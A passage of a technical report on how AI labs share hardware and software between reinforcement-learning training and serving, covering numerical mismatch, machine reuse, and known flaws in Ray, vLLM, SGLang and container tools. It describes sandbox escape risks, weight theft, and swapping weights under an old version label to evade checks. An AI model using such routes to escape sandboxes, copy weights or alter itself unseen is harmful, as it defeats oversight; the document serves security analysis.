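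Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. If two experts have almost the same score for a token, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert the model uses, and every later layer then receives a different input. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these changes of expert greatly increase the number of extreme disagreements. In Yao and He's measurements of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changes of expert explained about 96% of the mismatch.

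Such disagreements matter because the standard training formula assumes that the rollouts come from exactly the model being trained. The trainer can correct for the difference by multiplying each token's effect on the update by the importance ratio, k = p/q, where p is the trainer's probability for the token and q is the engine's. For example, if the engine gives a token a probability of 20% and the trainer gives it 30%, k is 1.5. The token appears about 20 times in 100 samples from the engine, and counting each appearance 1.5 times gives a total of about 30, the number expected if the trainer had generated the samples itself.

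The exact ratio can be very unstable. If the engine picks a token with q = 0.001 and the trainer's p is 0.2, the ratio is 200 and that token can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling replaces the ratio k with min(k, C), where C is a fixed cap. With C = 2, the token gets a weight of 2 instead of 200. The correction is no longer exact, but the updates vary much less. IcePop, the method used in the GLM-5.1 run, ignores any token whose ratio is outside a chosen range. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a setting, so the cap is tighter for tokens with a high probability. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.7 for a token with p = 0.3 and 1.1 for one with p = 0.9. Their method had the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

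The zero-mismatch paper provides the best evidence that the mismatch itself can ruin a run. It describes an engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B. With vLLM, the score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching engine, it reached 0.534. The comparison used a simple training algorithm without the usual corrections, so it does not show that such collapses are common in practice.

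Old weights are a second source of mismatch and may need a different correction. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps. With matching weights and 16-bit numbers, it reached 46.5% accuracy. With an 8-bit engine and no correction, it reached 26.4%, but score centering, which removes a systematic error from the updates, brought it back to 46.5%. When the engine instead kept its original weights for all 40 steps, score centering reached 12.2%, and combining it with importance sampling reached 32.0%. Li and colleagues explain that the rounding error stays about the same size during training, while the error from old weights grows because each flawed update moves the trainer further from the engine.

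Other methods reduce the disagreement at its source. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal to run both training and rollouts in FP16, another 16-bit format, which has rounding errors about an eighth the size of BF16's but a smaller range. *Jet-RL* (2026) uses the same 8-bit precision for both. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order remove the effect of batch size but run more slowly. SGLang has a deterministic mode that uses such kernels, but according to its documentation, a full match requires the trainer to use them too.

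For mixture-of-experts models, the engine can record which experts it used so that the trainer uses the same ones. In Yao and He's system, this record takes 960 bytes per token, or about 126 MB for the longest rollouts (131,072 tokens). Instella-MoE's developers combined this method with truncated importance sampling.

The mismatch also slightly weakens the same-model assumption. Most of the differences are tiny, but a model's output depends on the software and the batch as well as the weights, so a safety test on one engine is only approximate evidence of how the same weights will behave on another.

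### A model that acts before it is finished

The passive-training assumption is reasonable for pre-training, where a model only predicts tokens in stored text. It also mostly holds when a model answers mathematics problems during reinforcement learning, because the grader only checks the text. But when the model has tools, a computer executes its output as commands.

That computer is often outside the pool of AI chips. Gao and colleagues run their environments on separate clusters of ordinary processors. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a model that learns to operate desktop software on virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, in episodes that can last more than 40 minutes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a code sandbox that runs as a separate service. By contrast, Yao and He put their code sandboxes on the inference nodes, so a model that breaks out of its sandbox is already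 on a machine that holds its weights. A separate cluster keeps the sandboxes off those machines, but it needs a network connection to the inference engine, and the company has to secure that connection.

According to Hugging Face, the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2.5 model with more than a hundred thousand different agent programs and environments, and processed millions of samples a day. People could read only a small fraction of those samples, so monitoring at that scale would have to be mostly automatic.

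A sandbox with no internet access can keep the actions of a model in training inside the company's systems. The protection then comes from the sandbox and its network rules, not from the model still being in training. Those rules can fail, as the 2026 incidents described in a later section show.

A company that starts monitoring at release would miss all of this activity, including the 100 million rollouts in Beam's case. The model may also not have had its final safety tests yet, and its behaviour can change with every update, so a test of one checkpoint is a less reliable guide to what the model will do a hundred updates later. If a model does something suspicious during a long rollout, investigators need to know which version of the weights was running then. SGLang can record this for each part of a response, and a company would have to save those records along with the model's commands.

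## How companies divide and share machines between training and serving

An inference engine does the same work whether it generates rollouts for a trainer or answers for customers, so a company could use one group of machines for both. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues describe a more divided layout that they say many AI organisations use. The training and rollout clusters are close together and exchange data over very fast networks. The serving clusters may be in other data centres, for operational isolation, and connect to the training side at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Different teams run the two sides but often work together on a shared inference engine.

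This description comes from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, and is not a survey of laboratories. The separation they describe also exists to keep services running smoothly. It helps security only if the company also restricts who can log in from one side to the other and what can cross the link.

### Idle chips in serving clusters

Companies size their serving clusters for the busiest moments. Gao and colleagues found that in a day of Microsoft traffic, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests, and in one five-minute window the busiest second had 4.2 times the window's average. They also replayed a day of production traffic on eight Nvidia H800s running Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. On average, the chips used 18.9% of their compute and 14.3% of their memory.

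The compute figure is easier to trust than the memory figure. If each chip held its own copy of the model, 14.3% can't be the share of memory occupied, because the weights alone take about 16 GB at 16 bits, a fifth of an H800's 80 GB. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found idle compute in production data from Alibaba, but very little free memory. Generative models serving users took up 94% of their chips' memory and used 5% of the compute. Some of that memory may still be available to lend, because serving software often reserves space for the key-value cache before it needs it.

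The simplest way to use idle chips is to switch whole machines to training when traffic is low, but customers would have to wait for the machines to switch back when traffic surged. Traffic can surge within a second or two, while loading a model and starting the serving engine took 32 to 58 seconds in Gao and colleagues' tests.

### Running rollouts on serving chips

ROSE avoids this wait by keeping two models on the same GPU, one that serves customers and one that generates rollouts. At the start of a reinforcement-learning job, it picks the serving GPUs with the lowest recent cache use and lends them only to that job. The rollout model is already installed there and takes at most five seconds to activate. The scheduler fills the job's own rollout GPUs first and sends the overflow to the borrowed ones. It assigns each turn separately, so a rollout can start on a borrowed GPU and continue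 on a dedicated one.

To protect response times, ROSE runs only one of the two models at any moment and gives customers priority. For each waiting request, it calculates the slack:

slack = (arrival time + allowed delay) − current time − predicted processing time

ROSE runs a piece of rollout work only if it fits within the smallest slack, or spare time, among all waiting customer requests. For example, if a request arrived 100 milliseconds ago, its first token is due within 500 milliseconds of arrival, and processing the prompt will take 250, the slack is 150 milliseconds. ROSE applies a similar rule to the time between tokens.

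ROSE also reserves some of the chip's memory for customers, for example 20% of the total. If customers' caches start to use this reserve, ROSE halves the memory allowed for rollout caches and cancels the rollout requests that no longer fit. The scheduler then sends those requests to other chips. The lower limit stays in place until the next training step, so that memory doesn't keep moving back and forth between the two models.

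In the test with the smaller models, 99% of customers' requests got their first token within 338 milliseconds, against a limit of 500. The 99th-percentile time per token was 136 milliseconds, against a limit of 150, but rose to 150.1, slightly over the limit, when the researchers doubled the customer traffic.

The table shows how much ROSE sped up training, measured in tokens processed per second. GRPO is the method described in the previous section. DAPO keeps generating rollouts until it has enough groups whose rollouts have differing scores. AReaL is a fully asynchronous training system.

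| ROSE compared with | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a fixed set of chips | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| DAPO on a fixed set of chips | 1.42 times | 3.31 times |
| AReaL | 1.44 times | 2.69 times |

DAPO benefits most with the larger model because its demand varies so much. In one run, it generated up to 5.7 times the usual number of rollouts in a single step.

These gains come mainly from having more chips. The larger run had 48 GPUs of its own and could borrow up to 64 more, so with GRPO it got 1.46 times the throughput from up to 2.3 times as many chips. The extra throughput is still worthwhile for a company whose serving chips would otherwise be idle. Compared with two systems that add temporary cloud GPUs, ROSE cut rollout time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

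ROSE is a research system tested with models of 8 and 32 billion weights and replayed customer traffic. It shows that this kind of sharing can work, but not that any frontier laboratory does it.

### Sending only the changed weights

The borrowed chips need new weights after every training step, and the link between data centres may be slow. ROSE exploits the fact that reinforcement learning changes very few of the stored weights at each step. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% stayed exactly the same, and around 99% did throughout training for the 8-billion-weight model.

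The researchers attribute this to training methods that deliberately keep each update small. Rounding probably contributes too. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step moves that weight by 0.000001, the trainer's more precise master copy records the change, but the 16-bit BF16 copy usually rounds to the same value as before. Only about one such weight in 120 would change in the BF16 copy at each step, close to the 1% the researchers measured.

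The trainer sends a list of which weights changed and by how much, and each serving machine adds the changes to its existing copy. A full 16-bit copy of a model with 32 billion weights takes about 64 GB. If 1% of the weights change and each entry in the list takes six bytes, the update is about 2 GB.

ROSE also sends the weights in pieces as they become ready, and each machine sends or fetches only the part it needs. These two measures cut the transfer time for the 32-billion-weight model from 192 seconds to 96, and sending only the changes cut it to 21. On a 1-gigabit-per-second link, sending only the changes cut the time from 584 seconds to 89. This stops being useful when more than about 20% of the weights change, because the list of positions becomes too long.

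Small updates also make it easier to train across a restricted connection. For a trillion-weight model, an update that changes 1% of the weights is about 60 GB. The 4 MB-per-second link in the earlier verification example could carry that in about four hours, compared with 35 hours for a full 4-bit copy. This assumes that very large models change as little per step as the ones tested. A thief who already had one copy could also keep it up to date with much smaller transfers, which matters for the bandwidth limits covered in a later section.

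A company that adopted ROSE would also weaken the assumption that access to training machines is separate from access to serving machines. The training system needs permission to send weights and rollout requests to machines that answer customers. An intruder who controlled the trainer could try to use that connection to reach the serving machines, and an intruder on a serving machine could copy a model that the company has not yet released. The ROSE experiments measured speed and response times but did not test resistance to attack.

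### Alibaba's shared cluster

Alibaba runs training and serving jobs in one large production cluster. Li and colleagues analysed six months of records covering 155,410 GPUs and jobs from 81 departments. Serving accounted for 54.6% of the workload, offline inference for 21.6% and training for 19.5%. Offline inference means batch jobs such as testing models or generating data. The records leave out the pre-training of the largest models, which Li and colleagues say typically runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware.

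In this Alibaba cluster, jobs of different types can run on the same server, usually on different GPUs. The six most common combinations included training with offline inference and serving with offline inference. Jobs now rarely share a single GPU, partly because they slow each other down and partly because generative models need so much memory. ROSE, by contrast, does share individual GPUs between jobs.

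Departments can also lend out GPUs that they have reserved for serving, usually at night, in return for a rebate. The cluster software suspends the serving program and runs a low-priority job on its GPUs. When the department wants them back, the low-priority job gets up to 60 seconds to save its work and exit, which takes 13 seconds on average. Low-priority jobs of all kinds raised the share of GPUs allocated to some job from 68% to 93%. Most of these jobs are offline inference, but about 6% of training also runs at low priority.

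Alibaba keeps the sleeping program's container on the server so that the program can restart quickly. A container is a package of files and settings that the operating system keeps apart from other programs. If the container includes model weights, they stay on the machine while another department's job runs there, and a program that broke out of its own container might be able to read them. Li and colleagues describe the isolation between jobs on a GPU as weak in the sense that the jobs slow each other down, not that they can read each other's data.

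### Moving chips between research and products

OpenAI has publicly described taking chips from research to serve customers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI is going into the new year with some real loser energy* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, on the image generator it launched in March 2025. OpenAI could not meet demand, so it decided to "take a bunch of compute from research" and use it for deployment, which Brockman called "sacrificing the future for the present".

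His remark is good evidence that a company can shift capacity between research and serving when a product is popular. It doesn't show whether OpenAI moved individual servers from one cluster to the other, or what it did to clean them. Anthropic's description of its capacity as a single pool also lacks these details about its own servers.

DeepSeek gave a more specific account in early 2025. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross node expert parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's text, the company ran its serving software on all its nodes during the day, when demand was high, and moved some of them to research and training at night. Serving ran on H800s and used the same number formats as training.

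The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reports DeepSeek's estimate that one day of serving cost $87,072. At $2 an hour for each H800, that pays for an average of about 1,800 chips, close to the 2,048 on which DeepSeek had trained its V3 model. DeepSeek's daily schedule clearly mixed serving and training, though the similar number of chips does not prove that the same machines were used for V3. An intruder who broke into one of these servers during the day might still have access when it switched to research work at night, unless DeepSeek wiped the machine in between.

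### The Colossus 1 lease

The whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, changed hands. Elon Musk's xAI built it mainly for its own Grok models, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026, and the combined AI business is called SpaceXAI.

In May 2026, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* announced that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1 and planned to use it to improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 GPUs. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reports that Anthropic took all of Colossus 1's computing power, and that Musk said SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2.

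Accounts of why SpaceX gave up the site focus on how well it suited training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware also points to the mixture of chips in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

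Mixing faster and slower chips is inefficient for a single large training run, because the faster chips have to wait for the slowest ones at every step. It matters less for serving, where each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips and handles its own requests. Musk's statement that SpaceX moved its training implies that some of it had been at Colossus 1, so the Tom's Hardware headline's claim that the site "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes too far.

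Anthropic's contract with SpaceX gives it access to capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's filing puts the contract's maximum value at $84.5 billion.

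At Colossus 1, training hardware became serving hardware for another company. At the second site, SpaceX trains its own model and rents capacity to a competitor in the same complex, though the two companies may use separate machines. The announced purpose of the deal is to serve Claude, but the machines could also do research work, and the quoted terms don't limit Anthropic to inference.

### Risks of reusing machines

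When a machine passes from one use to another, the main danger is the data left on its disks, which may include weights, users' prompts or passwords for other systems. A company can encrypt the disks and destroy the keys before handing the machine over, and replace any passwords stored there. This has to be automatic if machines change roles every day, as at DeepSeek. At Colossus 1 the two companies would have up to 90 days to do it, but they would have to cover more than 220,000 GPUs.

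Chips can also retain data. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find it in the Nvidia chips they tested. Apple and Qualcomm fixed some of their affected products, and AMD announced an optional mode to prevent the leak.

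Wiping disks and memory does not remove changes to firmware, the low-level software built into a machine's components. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium made a harmless change to the firmware of a server it had rented from IBM's cloud. It returned the server, rented it again, and found the change still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware before giving a server to a new customer. A company that moves machines between research and serving needs to do something similar, because an intruder's changes could otherwise move with the machines.

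### Risks of sharing machines at the same time

Sharing a machine simultaneously also allows attacks that need both programs to be running. One type uses a side channel, which reveals information indirectly, for instance through how long an operation takes. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside showed in 2018 that a program sharing an Nvidia GPU with a neural network could work out details of the network's structure from the GPU's performance counters. Nvidia then let administrators restrict access to the counters.

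ROSE would have a simple timing side channel, because rollouts slow down when customer traffic rises and anyone who can time them can estimate how busy the service is. That leak is minor compared with a copy of the weights. ROSE also moves blocks of memory between the two models' caches, which could cause a more serious leak. If the software did not clear a block first, or a bug let one program read a block that still belonged to the other, parts of customers' conversations could leak to the training side.

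One program may also be able to damage another's data. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto described GPUHammer, an attack that reads the same rows of GPU memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. On an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. Such an attack could therefore change a served model's weights without a new release, contrary to the assumption that the weights stay fixed between releases.

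Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which can repair a single flipped bit. The researchers produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory, so the result is weaker evidence about the hardware laboratories use.

### The landlord's access

A company that rents machines also has to consider the security risk from their owner, even if no one else uses them. The owner controls the building and the power, and may control the network, the firmware and the systems that start and repair the servers. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1, develops models that compete with Claude. How much it could see or change there depends on the contract and on who administers the servers.

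The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* quotes Anthropic's policy of working only with democratic countries where its supply chain of "hardware, networking, and facilities" will be secure. This policy limits which countries Anthropic works with but does not describe any particular protection against the owner of a data center it rents.

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips have a confidential-computing mode, which is meant to stop the owner of a server from reading the programs and data on it. A tenant that uses it doesn't have to trust the owner's staff as much. The owner can still cut the power and learn something from the timing and volume of the traffic.

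## The software both sides run, and the faults they share

Two clusters with different owners, buildings and networks may still run much of the same software. A flaw in that shared software is present in both clusters, and an intruder who can exploit it in one may be able to exploit it in the other.

### From the driver to the container

Programs that train or run models depend on several layers of other software. Most public evidence about these layers comes from open-source projects, and closed laboratories may use their own versions. One such project, Ray, is a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes it as software for both training and inference. Many developers use PyTorch, another of these projects, to write and train models. The vLLM engine also relies on PyTorch to pass data between machines, according to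 vLLM's *Security*.

| Layer | What it does | Code in training and serving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Gives programs access to the chip | Same | In colocated systems, training and generation take turns on one chip with one driver |
| Compiler | Translates a model's operations into chip instructions | Usually the same on TPUs | Google's XLA compiles both training and inference programs |
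| Kernels | Carry out each operation | Often different | SGLang's documentation |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips and machines | Often the same | PyTorch's distributed features in vLLM |
| Model code | Defines the network's layers | Related | The engine rearranges the trainer's weights before using them |
| Inference engine | Runs the model efficiently | Same for rollouts and serving, absent from the pre-training loop | vLLM and SGLang do both jobs |
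| Scheduler | Assigns work to machines | Often the same | Ray, and Alibaba's shared cluster |
| Container system | Packages programs and keeps them apart | Often the same | Alibaba runs training and serving containers on the same servers |

The trainer and the inference engine run related model code, but each has its own implementation of the network. With SGLang, the trainer sends weights in saved-checkpoint format, and the engine then rearranges the quantised layers to suit its kernels. A mistake in that rearrangement would change how the served model behaves but leave the trainer's copy intact.

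### A flaw copied between engines

A large model runs as many processes across many chips, and these processes constantly send each other messages. Several inference engines sent these messages using pickle, a Python data format. Messages in this format can contain code that runs when the receiving program unpacks them. The engines also accepted messages without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could connect to the right port could run their own code on the server.

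Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that its researchers first found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in five other products. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) covered the findings that November, and the details below describe the situation at that time. The version number for the TensorRT-LLM fix is from Cyberwarzone.

| Software | Flaw | Response by November 2025 |
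|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON, which carries only data |
| vLLM, older V0 engine | CVE-2025-30165 | The developers made the V1 engine, which lacks the flaw, the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Nvidia added a check on who sent each message, in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular replaced pickle with another data format |
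| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None listed | No fix |

The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's server borrowed from both SGLang and vLLM. Copying spread the flaw, but each project had to fix its own version. Meta fixed its code in October 2024, while vLLM and Nvidia fixed theirs in May 2025. If the projects had used one library for messages, a single fix would have reached each of them at its next update.

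An attacker who exploits the flaw could steal model data and passwords, or move on to other machines. Oligo Security found thousands of message ports of this type open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. An open port doesn't prove that the server behind it is vulnerable, and Oligo has a commercial interest because it sells software to detect such attacks. But the flaw itself is not in doubt, since four of the six developers issued fixes.

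The flaw also matters for training, because rollout machines run the same engines, hold unreleased weights and connect to the trainer. At least one frontier laboratory apparently uses an open engine, since xAI is on SGLang's list of adopters, which Oligo reproduces. The list includes no details of how xAI uses SGLang.

### Ray clusters

Ray's best-known vulnerability lets anyone who can reach a cluster's control interface run any program on the cluster without authentication. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's maintainers dispute the listing because they designed Ray for tightly controlled networks, so they issued guidance on safe set-up instead of a direct patch.

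Many users ignored the guidance. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand when they first studied the problem. Some were decoys that security researchers had set up, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

The attackers in this campaign mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They used Ray's own scheduler to start their programs on every machine in a cluster, limited processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, and hid their GPU use so that Ray's dashboard showed 0%. They also installed tools for stealing data. Someone trying to steal model weights could use the same access, since a job can usually read whatever the cluster's other jobs can.

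A second flaw undermines the advice to keep Ray on a private network. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes how an attacker could reach Ray through the browser of a developer who opened a malicious page or advertisement. The browser is already inside the network, so a firewall against incoming connections doesn't help. Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, and the record of the fix dates from November 2025. But in August 2026, according to The Next Web, the American cyber-defence agency CISA listed the flaw as under active attack and gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop using it.

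Version 2.52.0 also introduced an optional token, a shared secret that every machine and user of a cluster must present when the option is on. In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed the default as no authentication. Ray's development documentation from November 2026 describes tokens as on by default for every cluster from version 2.61.

The token controls who can use a cluster but does not separate the jobs inside it. Ray's security guidance leaves that separation to whoever runs the platform, so a company that ran training and serving jobs in one Ray cluster would have no barrier between them at this layer. Separate clusters are better, but they can still share a token. Ray's launch command copies the token stored on the computer that runs it, so an engineer who launched a training cluster and a serving cluster from the same laptop would give both the same token by default.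 Because Ray's tokens don't expire, an intruder who stole a shared token from the serving side could use it on the training side until somebody changed it, which would violate the separate-access assumption.

### Containers and trusted networks

Containers are often the main barrier between different jobs on one server. A container that uses an Nvidia GPU normally depends on the Nvidia Container Toolkit, whether the program inside trains a model or serves one. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take full control of the server and read the data of every other container on it, including any model weights. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and versions up to 25.3.0 of Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters. Nvidia fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8 and GPU Operator version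 25.3.1.

On a server that runs both training and serving jobs, like Alibaba's, an attacker who broke into a serving job could use such a flaw to reach a training job. Separate servers would block that route, but an attacker could still use the same flaw on each side.

The communication layer offers little protection once an intruder is on the network. According to vLLM's documentation, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted and accept connections without checking where they come from. PyTorch's developers left out these checks for speed, assuming that only trusted machines could connect.

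That basis is weaker when a model can run its own code on the same network. vLLM includes a demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container. By default, the container has no network isolation, so the code may be able to reach internal services, including PyTorch's. The tool is off unless an operator enables it, and vLLM recommends a stricter sandbox for production. The same risk applies to reinforcement-learning environments on the trainer's network.

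### Replacing the weights of a running engine

An engine that generates rollouts has to accept new weights while it runs. Customer-serving engines don't need this function between releases, and leaving it open would let an intruder swap or alter the model without triggering a release review. The company would still assume the weights were fixed, and checking the weight files on disk would not reveal the change, because the update alters the copy in the chips' memory.

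vLLM's developers have published conflicting information about how well they protect this function. Hao and colleagues write that the HTTP endpoints for weight transfer (the addresses where the server accepts such requests) work only if the operator turns on a development mode. A September 2026 copy of vLLM's security page lists the update endpoint as open to anyone who can reach the server, even if the operator has set a password for ordinary requests. It lists the endpoints that need development mode separately. An operator should therefore test the installed version and not rely on either description.

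Development mode also enables a function that runs arbitrary commands on the engine. vLLM calls this function "extremely dangerous". If a research team turns the mode on for reinforcement learning and the serving team later copies the configuration, the production engine will have both functions.

vLLM has other ways to change a running model. An optional control service, which runs on a separate port without authentication or encryption, can start a weight update if the operator has configured one. Users can also load adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour, but only if the operator has turned on two settings. The vLLM project advises operators to put the engine behind a proxy that forwards requests only to approved endpoints.

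SGLang is stricter. According to its December 2026 documentation, the engine rejects weight updates unless the operator has set a separate administrator key, and the ordinary user key does not work. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes a flaw in the update function of an earlier version, SGLang 0.4.6, which unpacked incoming weights unsafely and which an attacker could exploit remotely. ManageEngine's *CVE-2025-10164* lists version 0.5.4 as fixed. An attacker might therefore have used the update function to attack the server as well as to change the model.

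Investigators should be careful about relying on SGLang's record of which weights produced a response, because whoever sends new weights also chooses their version label. An intruder with the administrator key could install altered weights under the old label. A stronger check would compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in memory with one recorded at release, allowing for any way the engine has rearranged them.

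Locking this function is harder on serving machines that also generate rollouts, as in ROSE, because the operator would have to allow updates to the rollout model while blocking updates to the customer's model on the same chip.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Software can also change a model's behaviour without an attacker or any change to the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

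The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people got many bad answers in a row.

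The fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The second fault, a configuration error on the TPU servers for Anthropic's own service, began on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this fault or the next one.

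The third fault was in the code that chooses the next token. After the model calculates a probability for every token, the software keeps only the most likely ones and picks among them at random. The model calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some later operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then rank different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes excluded the most likely token from the choice.

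Anthropic had found a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company has since switched to a slightly slower, exact method.

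### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments, but says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, and symptoms varied across platforms in ways that did not point to one cause.

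A test can easily miss a fault as rare as the first one. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a test's 1,000 questions correctly. Chance alone would make its score vary by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation). If a misrouted question were 20 points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8% of questions would lower the average score by only 0.16 points. The test would need about 250,000 questions to reduce the chance variation to 0.08 points, half the size of that drop. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, which the 1,000-question test would probably have caught if it had run during that hour and gone through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

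Which platforms a fault affects matters as much to the same-model assumption as the size of the fault. The two TPU faults did not affect Amazon Bedrock or Vertex AI, so an outside tester using Claude on either platform would have seen neither fault, while some of Anthropic's direct customers were getting corrupted answers from a model with the same name and weights.

Anthropic's account covers the quality of answers and does not report that Claude became less safe. A fault in token selection could still affect safety in principle. For example, a model might respond to a dangerous request by starting a refusal with 97% probability and starting to help with 2%. If the software drops the most likely token, the remaining probabilities add up to only 3%, so the chance that the model starts to help rises to two-thirds. The model might still refuse in the next sentence, but a safety test run on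 an engine without the fault would not detect the change.

### Shared code or separate code

Sharing code makes this kind of drift less likely. If a company tests and serves a model with the same engine, kernels and settings, the test covers most of what customers will use. SGLang's developers recommend using their routing software in both training and deployment for this reason. Batch sizes and the trainer's kernels can still differ, so their claim that this eliminates differences is too strong. Shared code also gives auditors less to read and engineers fewer places to patch.

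Separate code can stop a fault from spreading, but only if the developers wrote it independently. The message-handling flaw appeared in products from different companies because their engineers had copied one another's code. Separate code also takes more work to check. Anthropic has to optimise Claude for each family of chip it uses and validate changes on all of them.

Sharing is most justified for kernels, model code and token selection, because an unnoticed difference between the two sides can make a safety test misleading. For schedulers, containers and weight updates, the greater danger is that one intrusion gives an attacker access to both sides. A company can use the same audited program for these jobs but run separate copies, with different keys, on networks that cannot reach each other. Both copies will still contain any undiscovered flaw, so once a fix appears, the company has to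 patch both at the same time. Attackers can often work out the flaw from the published fix, which makes whichever side is still unpatched an easier target.

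## Quantisation: how number formats link training to serving

A company may serve different weights from the ones it trained, even if it uses identical software for training and serving. Training usually keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, while serving may use 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time. The company can round the weights after training, during training, or in the training arithmetic itself. This choice affects how closely the served model matches the one the company trained and tested.

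### Rounding weights to four bits

Four bits can represent 16 different values. The simplest 4-bit format, INT4, uses the whole numbers from −8 to 7, together with a scale that converts them to real weights. For a weight w and a scale s, the conversion is:

q = clip(round(w ÷ s), −8, 7)

restored weight = s × q

The program divides the weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and clips any result outside the range to the nearest endpoint. The machine stores the result, q, and multiplies it by the scale before using the weight.

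Dividing the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 by a scale of 0.1 gives 7, −3.3, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying the rounded values by 0.1 gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the first weight is unchanged and the last becomes zero. None of the four is clipped, but a weight of 0.93 would round to 9, be clipped to 7 and come back as 0.70.

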